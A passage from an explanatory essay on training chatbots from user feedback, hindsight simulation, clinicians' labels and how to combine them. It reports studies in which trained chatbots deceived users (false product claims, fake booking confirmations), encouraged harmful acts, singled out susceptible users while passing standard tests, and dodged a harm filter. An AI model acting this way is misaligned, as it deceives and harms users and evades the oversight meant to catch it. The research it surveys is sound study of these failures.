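The theorem assumes that evaluators see the real outcomes. It doesn't bound the damage done by a simulator that predicts the wrong ones, and for that case the researchers rely on their argument about independence and on experiments. The result also depends heavily on the discount factor, which gives little weight to harms that begin many steps later. Such harms add little to the error, even if the user would care about them a great deal.

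### Training chatbots to sell televisions

The experiments trained two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, without human participants. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, decided what to buy, simulated the outcome and compared the service of two shops. The chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. In the hindsight condition, the customer chose the better shop after learning whether its purchase met its needs. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons for each of three settings: shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses.

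They trained the models with *PPO*, which uses a separate reward model as in ordinary RLHF, and with *DPO*, which adjusts the chatbot directly from the comparisons. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B in the shop.

| Training | Average rating (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight simulation | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, hindsight simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
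| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight simulation | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, ratings came close to the maximum while customers did very badly, with visits scoring −0.71 on average. Since no visit can score below −1, at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable. The harm was greater when training used a reward model. Hindsight feedback still worked when the small model simulated the outcomes itself, although its simulations were less accurate.

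One simulated customer needed a television with 8K resolution. The cheapest, at $1,010, had no resolution listed, but a chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended it as an 8K model. After hindsight training, the chatbot recommended a $1,438 television that was 8K.

Hindsight training did not always make the chatbot candid. Another customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the shop sold one for $950 and another for $770. The chatbot said only the $950 one was suitable, and the customer bought it. In most of the experiments, customers learned only about the product they had bought, so the outcome would not reveal that the cheaper dishwasher also had adjustable racks.

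The effects of training in the shop partly carried over to other tasks. Llama-3-8B's accuracy at recognising false answers to questions fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate feedback and was 58% after hindsight training. A measure of sycophancy hardly changed. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports further tests of the models trained on immediate feedback and concludes that such training systematically makes models more indifferent to the truth.

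### Two hundred shoppers

To find out whether real people would react the same way, the researchers recruited 200 adults online and gave each one shopping task with a requirement, such as 8K resolution. Half used a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with hindsight simulation. Participants could ask about the feature or the price, then decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

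| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings were nearly equal, so a developer who had only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that served people better. Their second ratings differed clearly. Among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the immediate rating had no detectable correlation with how well they had done.

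This is good evidence that people can be satisfied with advice that fails them, at least when they can't check it. But participants spent about five minutes on an imaginary purchase and received replies written in advance, from only ten scenarios. They also learned the product's true features rather than a simulated outcome, so the study doesn't test whether people give accurate ratings when the simulator may be wrong.

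In a separate check on the simulated customer, 30 people compared two shops in each of ten scenarios. The majority preferred the same shop as Llama-3.1-70B in all ten. This is encouraging, but with so few scenarios the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 70%.

### Outcomes that nobody can look up

A television either has 8K resolution or doesn't, and the customer has said whether it matters. A simulator for Ruth's conversation couldn't rely on a table of features, because it would have to predict how her sister will react to the message and how Ruth will feel about it. If the simulator has learned from stories in which harsh words help people resolve their conflicts, it may predict reconciliation too often. A chatbot trained on its predictions would then recommend harsh messages, even though it has no incentive to deceive Ruth.

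In the shop, the simulator can work out whether the television is suitable without reading the conversation. But Ruth's sister will read what the chatbot wrote, so the simulator has to read it too. Training could then favour wording that makes the simulator predict a good outcome, regardless of what a real sister would do.

Hindsight simulation avoids the memory errors that affect real follow-ups, because evaluators can read the conversation while rating it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that situations with many stages will need more adaptive simulations than theirs. Their results support the method for advice whose outcomes can be checked, but its value for emotional conversations is still mostly a guess.

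### Chatbots that learned to find susceptible users

An earlier study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), examined how far a chatbot might go to earn a thumbs-up. The researchers started with a version of Llama-3-8B already trained by its developers to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, then started another round.

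In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved if it supported them. In another, the chatbot tried to make a booking, such as a flight, and received an error message that the user couldn't see. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging drug use in the first setting and telling users in the second that failed bookings had gone through. Hindsight ratings would help with the bookings, since users would soon discover that they had no ticket.

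The results for hindsight ratings were less encouraging in a third setting. Undecided users asked whether to try something risky, such as smoking, and the simulation gave those who tried it a pleasant experience. These users then rated the chatbot more highly, and it learned to leave out the risks. They gave their ratings after they had acted but before any harm had appeared. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting is unrealistic, but a person's first cigarette is often less off-putting than the effects of smoking for twenty years.

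The therapy result depends on users who reward bad advice, so the researchers reduced their share to 2%. They described these users to the chatbot as gullible or overdependent, and the others as independent. The chatbot learned to encourage the susceptible users and advise the rest properly. It did the same when the descriptions no longer called the susceptible users gullible. Someone reading 100 randomly chosen transcripts would have a 13% chance of seeing no susceptible user. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the chatbot scored the same as before training.

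Two remedies worked only in part. When the researchers mixed in safety examples, making up as much as three quarters of the training data, the therapy chatbot scored better on the standard tests but remained nearly as harmful. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it labeled harmful before they could affect training helped more, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and instead tried to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. Even a classifier that was accurate before training can fail in this way, because training selects for the harmful replies it misses.

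The researchers found similar results with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but they only tested simulated users. They built the susceptibility into the simulation, so the study doesn't measure how many real people would reward a chatbot for such advice, though it does show that a small number might be enough.

Later work makes parts of this picture more plausible. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), language models trained to win over simulated audiences in sales, elections and social media became more harmful as they became more persuasive. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found that giving 14 models a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. The test didn't involve training on user feedback, but it suggests that how much current models agree depends on who they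 are talking to.

### How a weak preference can become a strong habit

Real raters seem to favour agreement much less than the simulated users did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a language model to grade three large collections of human comparisons on how agreeable each reply was and whether the user's claim was sound. In the table, a margin of +10 means that raters preferred the more agreeable reply 10 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one.

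| Collection | Who compared the replies | Margin, all claims | Margin, invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, as if the request were theirs | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference was weak and often appeared where the user was right and agreement was appropriate, which is evidence that people don't always reward flattery. But the preference was strongest when users judged replies to unsound claims about morals or relationships, which is fairly close to Ruth's situation. The annotators in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable reply to such claims. The collections also differ in their prompts and chatbots, so the choice of raters may not explain all of the difference.

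Even a weak preference among raters can have a large effect on a chatbot trained on their ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that if raters favour replies that match the user's premise, a reward model can learn to reward agreement in general, and training a chatbot with that reward model makes it agree with false premises more often.

Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the chatbot. Developers usually penalise a chatbot for moving away from its original behaviour. With the standard penalty, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of one reply over another by exp(lead / β), where the lead is the difference in their reward scores and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to write an agreeable or a critical reply, and raters prefer the agreeable one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula,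 the agreeable reply has a lead of 0.20. The trained chatbot would then give the agreeable reply 88% of the time with β = 0.1, and 98% of the time with β = 0.05.

Real replies differ in many ways besides agreement, and developers stop training well before this theoretical optimum. Other signals can also cancel the preference. That may be why Anthropic's standard reward model showed no preference for disempowering replies in the best-of-N test.

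Letting an automated judge choose instead of users doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for values that might lead a language model to favour sycophantic replies, such as supportiveness and social harmony. They trained a small model against rubrics that emphasised these values and against matching rubrics that suppressed them. Training with the emphasising rubrics produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than training with the suppressing ones. The increase is modest, and values picked at random had effects in both directions, but a developer who writes "be supportive" into a rubric could encourage the agreement that the judge was supposed to prevent.

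### Hearts and thumbs-ups at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained chatbots on the heart reactions that users of Meta AI can attach to a reply. Users give hearts to about 0.1% of messages, often to end a conversation warmly. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these hearts. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which users gave hearts.

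They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight on this reward. In a live trial, users gave hearts 9.7% more often to the version with a moderate weight, and 28% more often to the version with a high weight, than to the version with none. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Those scores came from other reward models trained on expert annotators' labels, so users' immediate approval rose while performance by observers' standards declined. Part of the decline may have occurred because less of the training was devoted to helpfulness and safety.

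The chatbots also became bubblier, and when training put too much weight on hearts, they began adding farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users had tended to give hearts at the end of pleasant conversations, and the chatbots learned to copy those endings, though users presumably didn't want a chatbot that kept saying goodbye. Han and colleagues found that the reward model also sometimes penalised justified refusals, because people rarely react warmly to being refused.

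Another Meta team had similar problems while developing AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *CharacterFlywheel* that models that predict users' thumbs-ups were unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning. Users often gave the thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. They also tended to give it to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, so the reward favoured long answers over questions. In Ruth's case, the clinician objected that the chatbot never asked what she wanted from her sister, a question that a reward like this would discourage.

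The team kept the thumbs-up predictions as one of several scores for choosing training examples, and relied mainly on comparisons by trained annotators. There was still a risk of optimising too hard. The reward model for user traffic rated the twelfth version of the chatbot above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range, but a measure of how deeply users engaged fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues were trying to increase engagement, so even their successful versions are weak evidence about whether users were better off.

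### What OpenAI says about the GPT-4o update

The best-known problem with user feedback in a deployed chatbot followed an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

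In an earlier, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. By that account, the case resembles a real-world version of the shopping experiment, though OpenAI was more cautious about the cause in its later post.

The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. It also changed memory and used fresher data, among other changes, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that the changes together may have made the model more sycophantic by weakening the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift. Neither post reports a test of the same update without the thumbs data, so it is unknown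 how much of the sycophancy came from that data.

The posts are clearer about how OpenAI chose between conflicting judgements. Before the release, users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, while some of the company's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' judgement and later called this the wrong decision. The testers were not clinicians and had only a vague impression, but that impression was a better guide than the trial.

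User feedback was still useful as one of the signals OpenAI monitored over the following weekend, when the company realised something was wrong. People may have liked a few flattering replies but disliked them after two days, or users outside the trial may have noticed problems that the smaller group missed.

### When the chatbot changes what the user wants

In the shopping experiments, customers' requirements never change. Suppose instead that a chatbot persuades a customer who wanted 8K resolution that nobody can tell 8K from 4K. She buys a 4K television, learns that it is 4K, and is happy with it. The purchase scores −1 by her original requirement, but she gives the chatbot an excellent rating in hindsight. Her rating could be the same whether the chatbot gave her sensible advice or talked her into buying whatever was in stock.

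*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem mathematically. In its model, how a person evaluates an event depends on their *cognitive state*, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and an AI system can change that state. For example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first, he would rate this at −100, but one exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he rates it at +100.

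A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them loses 100 points on the first exposure and gains 100 on each later one, so converting him becomes worthwhile after three rounds. If the system instead uses only Bob's final judgement of everything that happened, converting him becomes worthwhile after one round, because the converted Bob approves of the exposure that converted him. Carroll and colleagues conclude that rewarding people's final judgement gives a system full freedom to influence them.

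Colin resembles Bob. Even if hindsight simulation accurately showed Colin losing the friend who doubted him, a month later he would consider the loss an improvement. The theorem in *RLHS* doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the user's preferences stay fixed.

A developer could try to prevent it by judging the outcome by the user's original values, but those may be the wrong ones. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy user who at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot trained on his initial preferences might encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Ruth's original values would be the ones she held on an evening when she was furious with her sister.

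Training a system on longer-term results also has mixed effects. It discourages clickbait, which gets clicks at first but later makes users trust the recommendations less. But it can also reward the system for influencing people in ways that take time to work, such as converting Bob.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. One cautious objective allows the system to influence a person only if every version of that person who could result would consider its behaviour at least as good as doing nothing. The unconverted Bob rejects every exposure, so the system has to leave him alone. Colin would judge almost any advice that affected his friendship differently before and after his conversation, so a chatbot following this rule could say very little to him about the friendship.

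## Proposals for which label should guide the reward model

None of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues examined is both safe and practical. Developers still have to train their chatbots on some objective, so they can only choose which mistakes to risk, based on whose label they trust when the labels conflict.

### The user's immediate rating

The main argument for immediate ratings is autonomy. Ruth is an adult, and she should decide how to talk to her sister, not a chatbot company. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) similarly argues that if the company trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Immediate ratings are also plentiful, and a chatbot trained on them is unlikely to lecture users. Even Anderson and colleagues, who object to relying on approval for personal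 advice, consider it a reasonable objective for tasks such as coding and summarising, where users can usually judge the result immediately.

For personal advice, the argument from autonomy is weaker than it looks, because a user who gives a reply a thumbs-up isn't asking the chatbot to write similar replies for other people. Ruth decided to send the message, but her rating also helps shape the replies that strangers receive, and some of them would rather be talked out of sending one like it. A company can respect Ruth's instructions without training its chatbot to produce whatever pleases her.

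Relying on immediate ratings doesn't keep agendas out, although a defender could argue that every alternative lets someone with an agenda overrule the user. Anderson and colleagues point out that usage-based pricing and retention targets reward companies for keeping people talking, so a company has a financial reason to find the argument from autonomy convincing.

### The judgement the user stands by later

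A developer who trains on retrospective ratings can also claim to respect autonomy, because the user still decides whether the conversation was harmful. It would be odd to defer to Ruth's opinion on the evening she was furious but ignore her opinion now that she knows what happened.

Colin's case is the main difficulty for this position, because the conversation shaped the judgement he stands by. A developer could ask for later ratings, perhaps after a week and again after three months, and count only judgements that last. That would filter out passing moods, but it would still count Colin's gratitude. Later endorsement is therefore a sensible default for people whose judgement the conversation has not damaged, but someone else has to identify those whose judgement it has. Gebreegziabher and colleagues avoid the problem in their browser extension, which records both ratings without treating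 either as correct.

Critics also object that contacting people later to ask about regret is intrusive, and that a company with a reason to collect such data may collect too much. Anderson and colleagues accept this and recommend asking only volunteers and collecting as little information as possible. They add that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which also has long-term effects on people's lives, and that nobody audits those effects.

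### Professional standards

Colin's case is also the best argument for using clinicians' ratings, since neither of his own ratings would reveal a problem. Chi and colleagues found that lay readers can miss agreement that experts notice. They recommend evaluation informed by clinical expertise to complement users' ratings, not replace them.

A clinician's authority over a patient normally depends on the patient's consent. Patients can choose their treatment, question the clinician or go to a different one. Ruth asked for help with a message and never agreed to let a psychiatrist she will never meet decide which drafts she may see. Relying on clinicians alone also gives one group the power to define the correct response. Patients, caregivers, peer support specialists and community health workers, all mentioned by Jafari and colleagues, have relevant experience too and may judge a reply by different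 standards.

One proposal is to limit professional authority to cases where the stakes are high and the user's judgement is immature or impaired. OpenAI has moved in this direction for teenagers. Its models are supposed to take extra care with them on subjects such as self-harm, disordered eating and romantic roleplay, and OpenAI says the American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of the principles. If developers applied the same idea to adults, clinicians would have a strong say in Colin's conversation and very little in Ruth's.

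### Keeping experts' disagreement

A developer who defers to clinicians still has to decide which ones, since psychiatrists can disagree widely about the same reply. The usual solution is to average their scores, which Jafari and colleagues oppose. If three psychiatrists score one reply 5, 5 and 2, and another 4, 4 and 4, both replies average 4. A reward model trained on the averages therefore learns to score them equally, even though one psychiatrist thinks the first reply is bad.

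Jafari and colleagues would instead ask experts to state their clinical outlook before rating, and would store that outlook with each rating. Developers would measure agreement separately for each quality, such as empathy or correctness, and average the scores only where experts mostly agree. They would also disclose whose perspectives had shaped the system. Strong disagreement about a reply would prompt more cautious behaviour or human review.

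A chatbot can send only one reply, so a developer who keeps separate scores from the user at the time, the user later, and an observer still needs a rule for combining them. That rule is explicit, and the developer can change it later without collecting new ratings. For example, a developer could use the lowest of the three scores when a user might be suicidal and the average the rest of the time.

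A more serious problem is that if the chatbot becomes more cautious whenever psychiatrists disagree, the one who worried about cold replies driving people away is always overruled. Jafari and colleagues themselves warn that cutting off a supportive conversation to send someone to a professional can hurt people who have little access to professionals, while failing to do so can hurt people in an acute crisis. Human review would avoid this problem, but a popular chatbot would probably produce far more contested conversations than people could review. Some disagreements are also likely to arise because one psychiatrist misread the conversation, and that mistake would be enough to make the chatbot more cautious.

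The proposal works best for a product with a known purpose. A crisis line, for example, could give more weight to psychiatrists whose approach suits its callers. Developers of a general-purpose chatbot can't know in advance whether a user will be casually curious about coping strategies or in danger. Jafari and colleagues describe switching between standards during a conversation as an open problem.

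### An opt-in mode for long-term well-being

Anderson and colleagues want chatbot companies to leave the ordinary chatbot as it is and also let users choose at least one widely available mode that is trained and tested for long-term well-being. In this mode, the user would pick a role for the chatbot: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks the problem through with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the chatbot disagreed, it would have to give a brief reason based on the evidence or on the user's stated goals, and the user could overrule it or switch modes.

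One example in the proposal is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. It is reasonable to suggest once that the other person is probably just busy, but repeating this for weeks can keep the user from facing the truth, even though no single reply looks bad. The proposed mode would monitor whole conversations for patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance, growing certainty based on weak evidence, and disrupted sleep or work. It could then slow the conversation down or point out the pattern before suggesting outside help.

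Colin exactly fits the description of growing certainty based on weak evidence, but he would have to opt in. He already feels surrounded by people who doubt him, so he is unlikely to choose a chatbot that might doubt him too. Ruth might choose the coach in a calm week, then switch to the concierge on the one evening she needs a coach. A day's delay before switching would hold her to her calmer choice, but it would also weaken her freedom to override the chatbot, which is the proposal's main defence against the charge of paternalism. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults, labels and interface design can steer people even when they are free to choose.

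Another objection is that companies could offer these roles without changing how they train the model. Anderson and colleagues reply that training for approval would keep working against the roles and might gradually weaken them. This is plausible, but they don't test it. Instructions alone can have a large effect, as they did on accuracy in Naveed and Fain's study. A company could test this by randomly assigning volunteers to a coach with special instructions or one with special training, then comparing how much regret each group reports a month later.

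### What companies' published rules require

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for how its models should behave, allows a chatbot to politely push back on a request that seems to go against the user's best interests, but the chatbot should respect the user's final decision. If someone asks whether to leave a partner they are no longer sure they like, the chatbot should help them work out what has changed rather than answer yes or no. In Ruth's case, this suggests the chatbot should question the draft, then write it if she insists.

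The rule against sycophancy is a default, so a user who explicitly asks for flattery can have it, but no user can switch off the rule that the chatbot must not undermine their relationships with other people. In one *Model Spec* example, a person is thinking of dropping all their friends because they never understand. The chatbot may sympathise, but it must not encourage the person to rely on it instead. Colin's gratitude would therefore not excuse a chatbot that helped to drive away his friend. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that an August 2026 update also clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which would presumably cover Colin's plot.

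In its written rules, OpenAI gives users' immediate approval limited authority. Anthropic similarly describes sycophancy as telling users what they want to hear rather than what is true and helpful. But these statements cover how a chatbot should behave, not which labels should train it. OpenAI deliberately keeps the details of training out of its rules. It also says it intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", which leaves open who decides what is beneficial.

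Written rules also don't guarantee that training will follow them. A reward model can reward flattery even when the company sincerely forbids it. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such rules, notes that the sycophantic GPT-4o update violated OpenAI's own. OpenAI acknowledges that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with its rules, and says it treats this as a serious bug.

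### Three replies to Ruth

Most developers will probably want to use more than one kind of label, and the results then depend on how they combine them. Suppose the chatbot could send Ruth any of these replies:

- The *angry draft* accuses her sister of years of selfishness and urges Ruth to send it tonight.
- The *firm draft* asks her sister to do more for their father, leaves out the accusations, and comes with a suggestion to reread it in the morning.
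- The *question* asks Ruth what she wants from her sister and offers no draft until she answers.

The table gives invented figures for the share of users like Ruth who would approve of each reply immediately, the share who would endorse it a week later, and the share of clinicians who would flag it as harmful.

| Reply | Immediate approval | Later endorsement | Clinician flags |
|---|---|---|---|
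| Angry draft | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Firm draft | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Question | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.02 |

Training on approval alone would favour the angry draft, training on later endorsement alone would favour the firm draft, and training only to avoid clinicians' flags would favour the question. The simplest way to combine labels is a weighted sum. With a weight of 0.9 on approval and 0.1 on later endorsement, the angry draft scores 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.80. Another way is to rule out replies that too many clinicians would flag, then choose the remaining reply with the highest approval.

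| Rule | Angry draft | Firm draft | Question | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 0.9, later endorsement 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.745 | 0.46 | Angry draft |
| Approval 0.5, later endorsement 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.725 | 0.50 | Firm draft |
| Highest approval, flags at most 0.10 | Ruled out | 0.75 | 0.45 | Firm draft |
| Highest approval, flags at most 0.05 | Ruled out | Ruled out | 0.45 | Question |

The rows differ only in the developer's rule. With the weighted sum, the choice switches from the angry draft to the firm one when the weight on approval drops below about 0.78. More data can't show whether 0.7 or 0.9 is the right weight, because the weight reflects how much the developer trusts Ruth's judgment tonight compared with her judgment next week. Similarly, the limit on flags reflects the developer's decision about how many clinicians must object to overrule her.

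These figures are chosen to make the labels conflict. For simpler requests, one reply is probably often best on all three labels, and any of these rules would then lead to the same choice.

### Weights that don't mean what they seem to

The weighted sum has another problem when it combines reward-model scores rather than percentages. If 80% of users prefer the angry draft to the firm one, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the angry draft a lead of 1.39 points in the users' reward model. If 60% of clinicians prefer the firm draft, it leads by only 0.41 in theirs. Even with equal weights, adding the two scores gives the angry draft a lead of 0.98, because the clinicians disagree with each other more than the users do and so have less influence on the total.

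A weighted sum also lets enough approval make up for any amount of risk. A developer could subtract a penalty for flags, but in Ruth's case, with her own ratings weighted equally at 0.5 each, the flags would need a weight of more than 3.75 for the sum to favor the question. A limit of 0.05 on flags produces the same choice, because it rules out any reply above the limit, however much approval that reply gets.

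With a rule this strict, tiny differences near the limit can change the result. If 8 out of 100 clinicians flagged the firm draft, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%, so the developer wouldn't know whether the draft was above or below either limit in the table.

It also matters whether the limit applies to each reply or to the average. Suppose the chatbot gives 2% of users replies that 90% of clinicians would flag, and gives everyone else replies that 1% would flag. The average is 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 2.8%, below a limit of 5%. The simulated therapy chatbot that learned to single out susceptible users could have passed a limit on the average.

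For Colin, a limit on the share of clinicians who flag a reply works well. Suppose a reply that confirms the plot would get 0.90 for approval and 0.85 for later endorsement, but 95% of clinicians would flag it. A reply that sympathises with his fear, without agreeing that anybody is watching him, would get 0.50 and 0.45, and 5% of clinicians would flag it. The confirming reply scores higher however Colin's two ratings are weighted, but a 10% limit on flags selects the sympathetic one. The same limit selects the firm draft for Ruth. A 4% limit would rule out both of Colin's replies, so a developer would have to find another.

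### Separate reward models

A developer can train separate reward models on immediate ratings, retrospective ratings and clinicians' labels, then combine their scores, instead of merging the labels before training. The developer can then change the weight given to each model without collecting new labels, and can vary the weights by subject or age group. For example, the clinicians' model could have little weight when a user asks for a shorter email and much more when a user says people are spying on them. Disagreements between the models would also help identify replies that people should check.

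To choose the weights, the system has to recognise which kind of conversation it is. Ruth's request looks much like a request to shorten an email, and a system that classified it as a writing task would apply the weights that make the angry draft score higher. Each reward model also makes its own mistakes, so a chatbot trained to satisfy all of them at once has more than one set of mistakes to exploit.

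### Predicting later ratings from a small sample

Retrospective ratings are too scarce to train a chatbot on directly. Anderson and colleagues describe several substitutes. The least demanding is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to consider someone else's perspective, though researchers would first have to check that these features predict good outcomes. The most demanding is to compare whole conversations by how they turned out. A *value model* falls between the two. It learns from conversations whose outcomes are known, then predicts the outcome of an unfinished conversation from what the user and chatbot have written so far.

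A value model can also help with the credit-assignment problem. Suppose that when Ruth starts typing, the model estimates a 0.70 chance that she will later endorse the conversation. The estimate falls to 0.50 after the chatbot writes the angry draft and rises to 0.65 after it suggests waiting until morning. The draft then scores −0.20 and the suggestion +0.15, so training can discourage one and encourage the other even though Ruth rates the whole conversation only once.

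If Ruth's real rating arrives, it corrects the predictions. If she later endorses the conversation, which counts as 1, the final step earns 1 − 0.65 = 0.35, and the whole conversation earns −0.20 + 0.15 + 0.35 = 0.30. That is her real rating minus the starting prediction of 0.70. If she regrets it, which counts as 0, the total is −0.70. No reply can change the starting prediction, so a poor value model may penalize the wrong reply but can't change which conversations earn the most. Anderson and colleagues note that this method, called *potential-based shaping*, helps to assign credit but does not specify the goal, so someone still has to choose later endorsement as that goal.

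The guarantee also depends on having the real rating. Most conversations won't have one, so the developer will have to use the value model's prediction instead, and the chatbot can then learn to produce whatever that model overrates. Developers would need to keep collecting real ratings from the newest version of the chatbot to notice this.

### Missing ratings and the people who don't answer

A value model's accuracy is limited by the sample it learns from, which will rarely be typical. In the study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues, most conversations had no second rating, and the extension missed some that participants had on their phones. Many of the sampled conversations were about homework, so a model trained on them would have little basis for predicting how people later feel about conversations on family quarrels.

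Missing ratings are most damaging when whether people answer depends on the rating they would give. Suppose 10,000 people receive the firm draft and 7,000 of them would endorse it a week later. One in five of those 7,000 answers the survey, but only one in twenty of the 3,000 with regrets does, because many of them have deleted the app or don't want to think about it. The developer receives 1,400 endorsements and 150 regrets, so later endorsement appears to be 90% instead of 70%. At the same response rates, later endorsement of the angry draft appears to be 68% instead of 35%.

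In the survey, the firm draft still leads on later endorsement, but by 22 percentage points instead of 35, which can change the result. With a weight of 0.75 on approval and 0.25 on later endorsement, the firm draft scores higher on the true figures, 0.738 to 0.725, but the angry draft scores higher on the survey's figures, 0.808 to 0.788. The developer's rule should protect Ruth, but it fails to do so because some people are missing from the survey.

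Statisticians can correct for some missing answers. If heavy users answer half as often as light users, the developer can count each heavy user's answer twice. This is called *inverse probability weighting*, and it works only if the heavy users who answer resemble those who don't. In the example, two users have identical logs, but the one who regrets the message is less likely to answer, so weighting based on the logs can't correct for the missing answers.

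A better approach is to choose a small random sample and use reminders and payment to try to reach everyone in it. If the developer picks 500 of the 10,000 people and reaches 450, of whom 315 endorse the draft, then the share for all 500 must lie between 63% (if everyone missing regrets it) and 73% (if nobody missing does). The original survey got 1,550 answers from people who chose to reply, but the same calculation gives a range of 14% to 98.5%, which is too wide to be useful.

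Colin would gladly answer any such survey. A perfect response rate would make the value model better at predicting his gratitude but a worse guide to whether the chatbot should have confirmed his beliefs.

### The sister and the neighbours

If the angry draft had frightened Ruth's sister into doing all the work for their father, Ruth might endorse the draft for years. Her initial and later ratings would then both train the chatbot to bully people effectively.

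Anderson and colleagues would add constraints for harm to other people, and somebody would have to judge that harm. A company can't reasonably contact the sister, who never agreed to take part and may not want Ruth's chatbot provider to know about the quarrel. It could show the draft to raters and ask how they would feel receiving it. They would probably object to the accusations, but they would have only Ruth's side of the story. They would also object to many hurtful messages that people are right to send, such as a son telling his violent father that he won't visit any more.

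For this reason, a strict limit makes more sense for serious harms, such as threats, harassment and false accusations, than for hurt feelings. A developer could treat ordinary hurt as one term in a weighted sum, where the user's interests can outweigh it. Confirming Colin's belief in a plot would break the strict limit if it encouraged him to accuse his neighbours. Ruth's angry draft would only lose some points, and it would still score highest if approval had a high enough weight.

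### Users who were right

Any rule that allows a user's judgment to be overruled will sometimes overrule a user who is right. Some people who write to a chatbot about a selfish sister have put up with her for twenty years, and their angry message to her is overdue. A few of the people who describe a van outside do have a stalker. A reward model trained on clinicians' labels is unlikely to identify these users better than the clinicians could.

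Overruling the user does more harm if the chatbot can only agree or refuse. A person with a stalker then gets no help, and may give up on the chatbot or find one that agrees with everything. The sympathetic reply to Colin does much less harm. It takes his fear seriously, and it could add that he should tell someone he trusts and call the police if he feels in danger, which is reasonable advice whether or not anybody is watching him. Ruth can still add the accusations to the firm draft herself.

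OpenAI's rule about respecting the user's final decision supports the same conclusion, but it applies after the reward model has made some replies much less likely, and the user can decide only about what the chatbot offers. If Ruth never sees an angry draft, she doesn't know that anyone has overruled her. She could ask for one explicitly, and a developer who cares about autonomy should make sure that the chatbot then writes it, perhaps with a warning.

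Developers are also likely to underestimate how often users were right. If the chatbot sends an angry draft that ends badly, the company may learn of Ruth's regret, but if it withholds a draft that would have ended years of exploitation, the company has no outcome to record. Over time, the retrospective ratings would contain many regrets about frank messages and hardly any about withheld ones, and each round of training could make the chatbot less likely to write frank messages.

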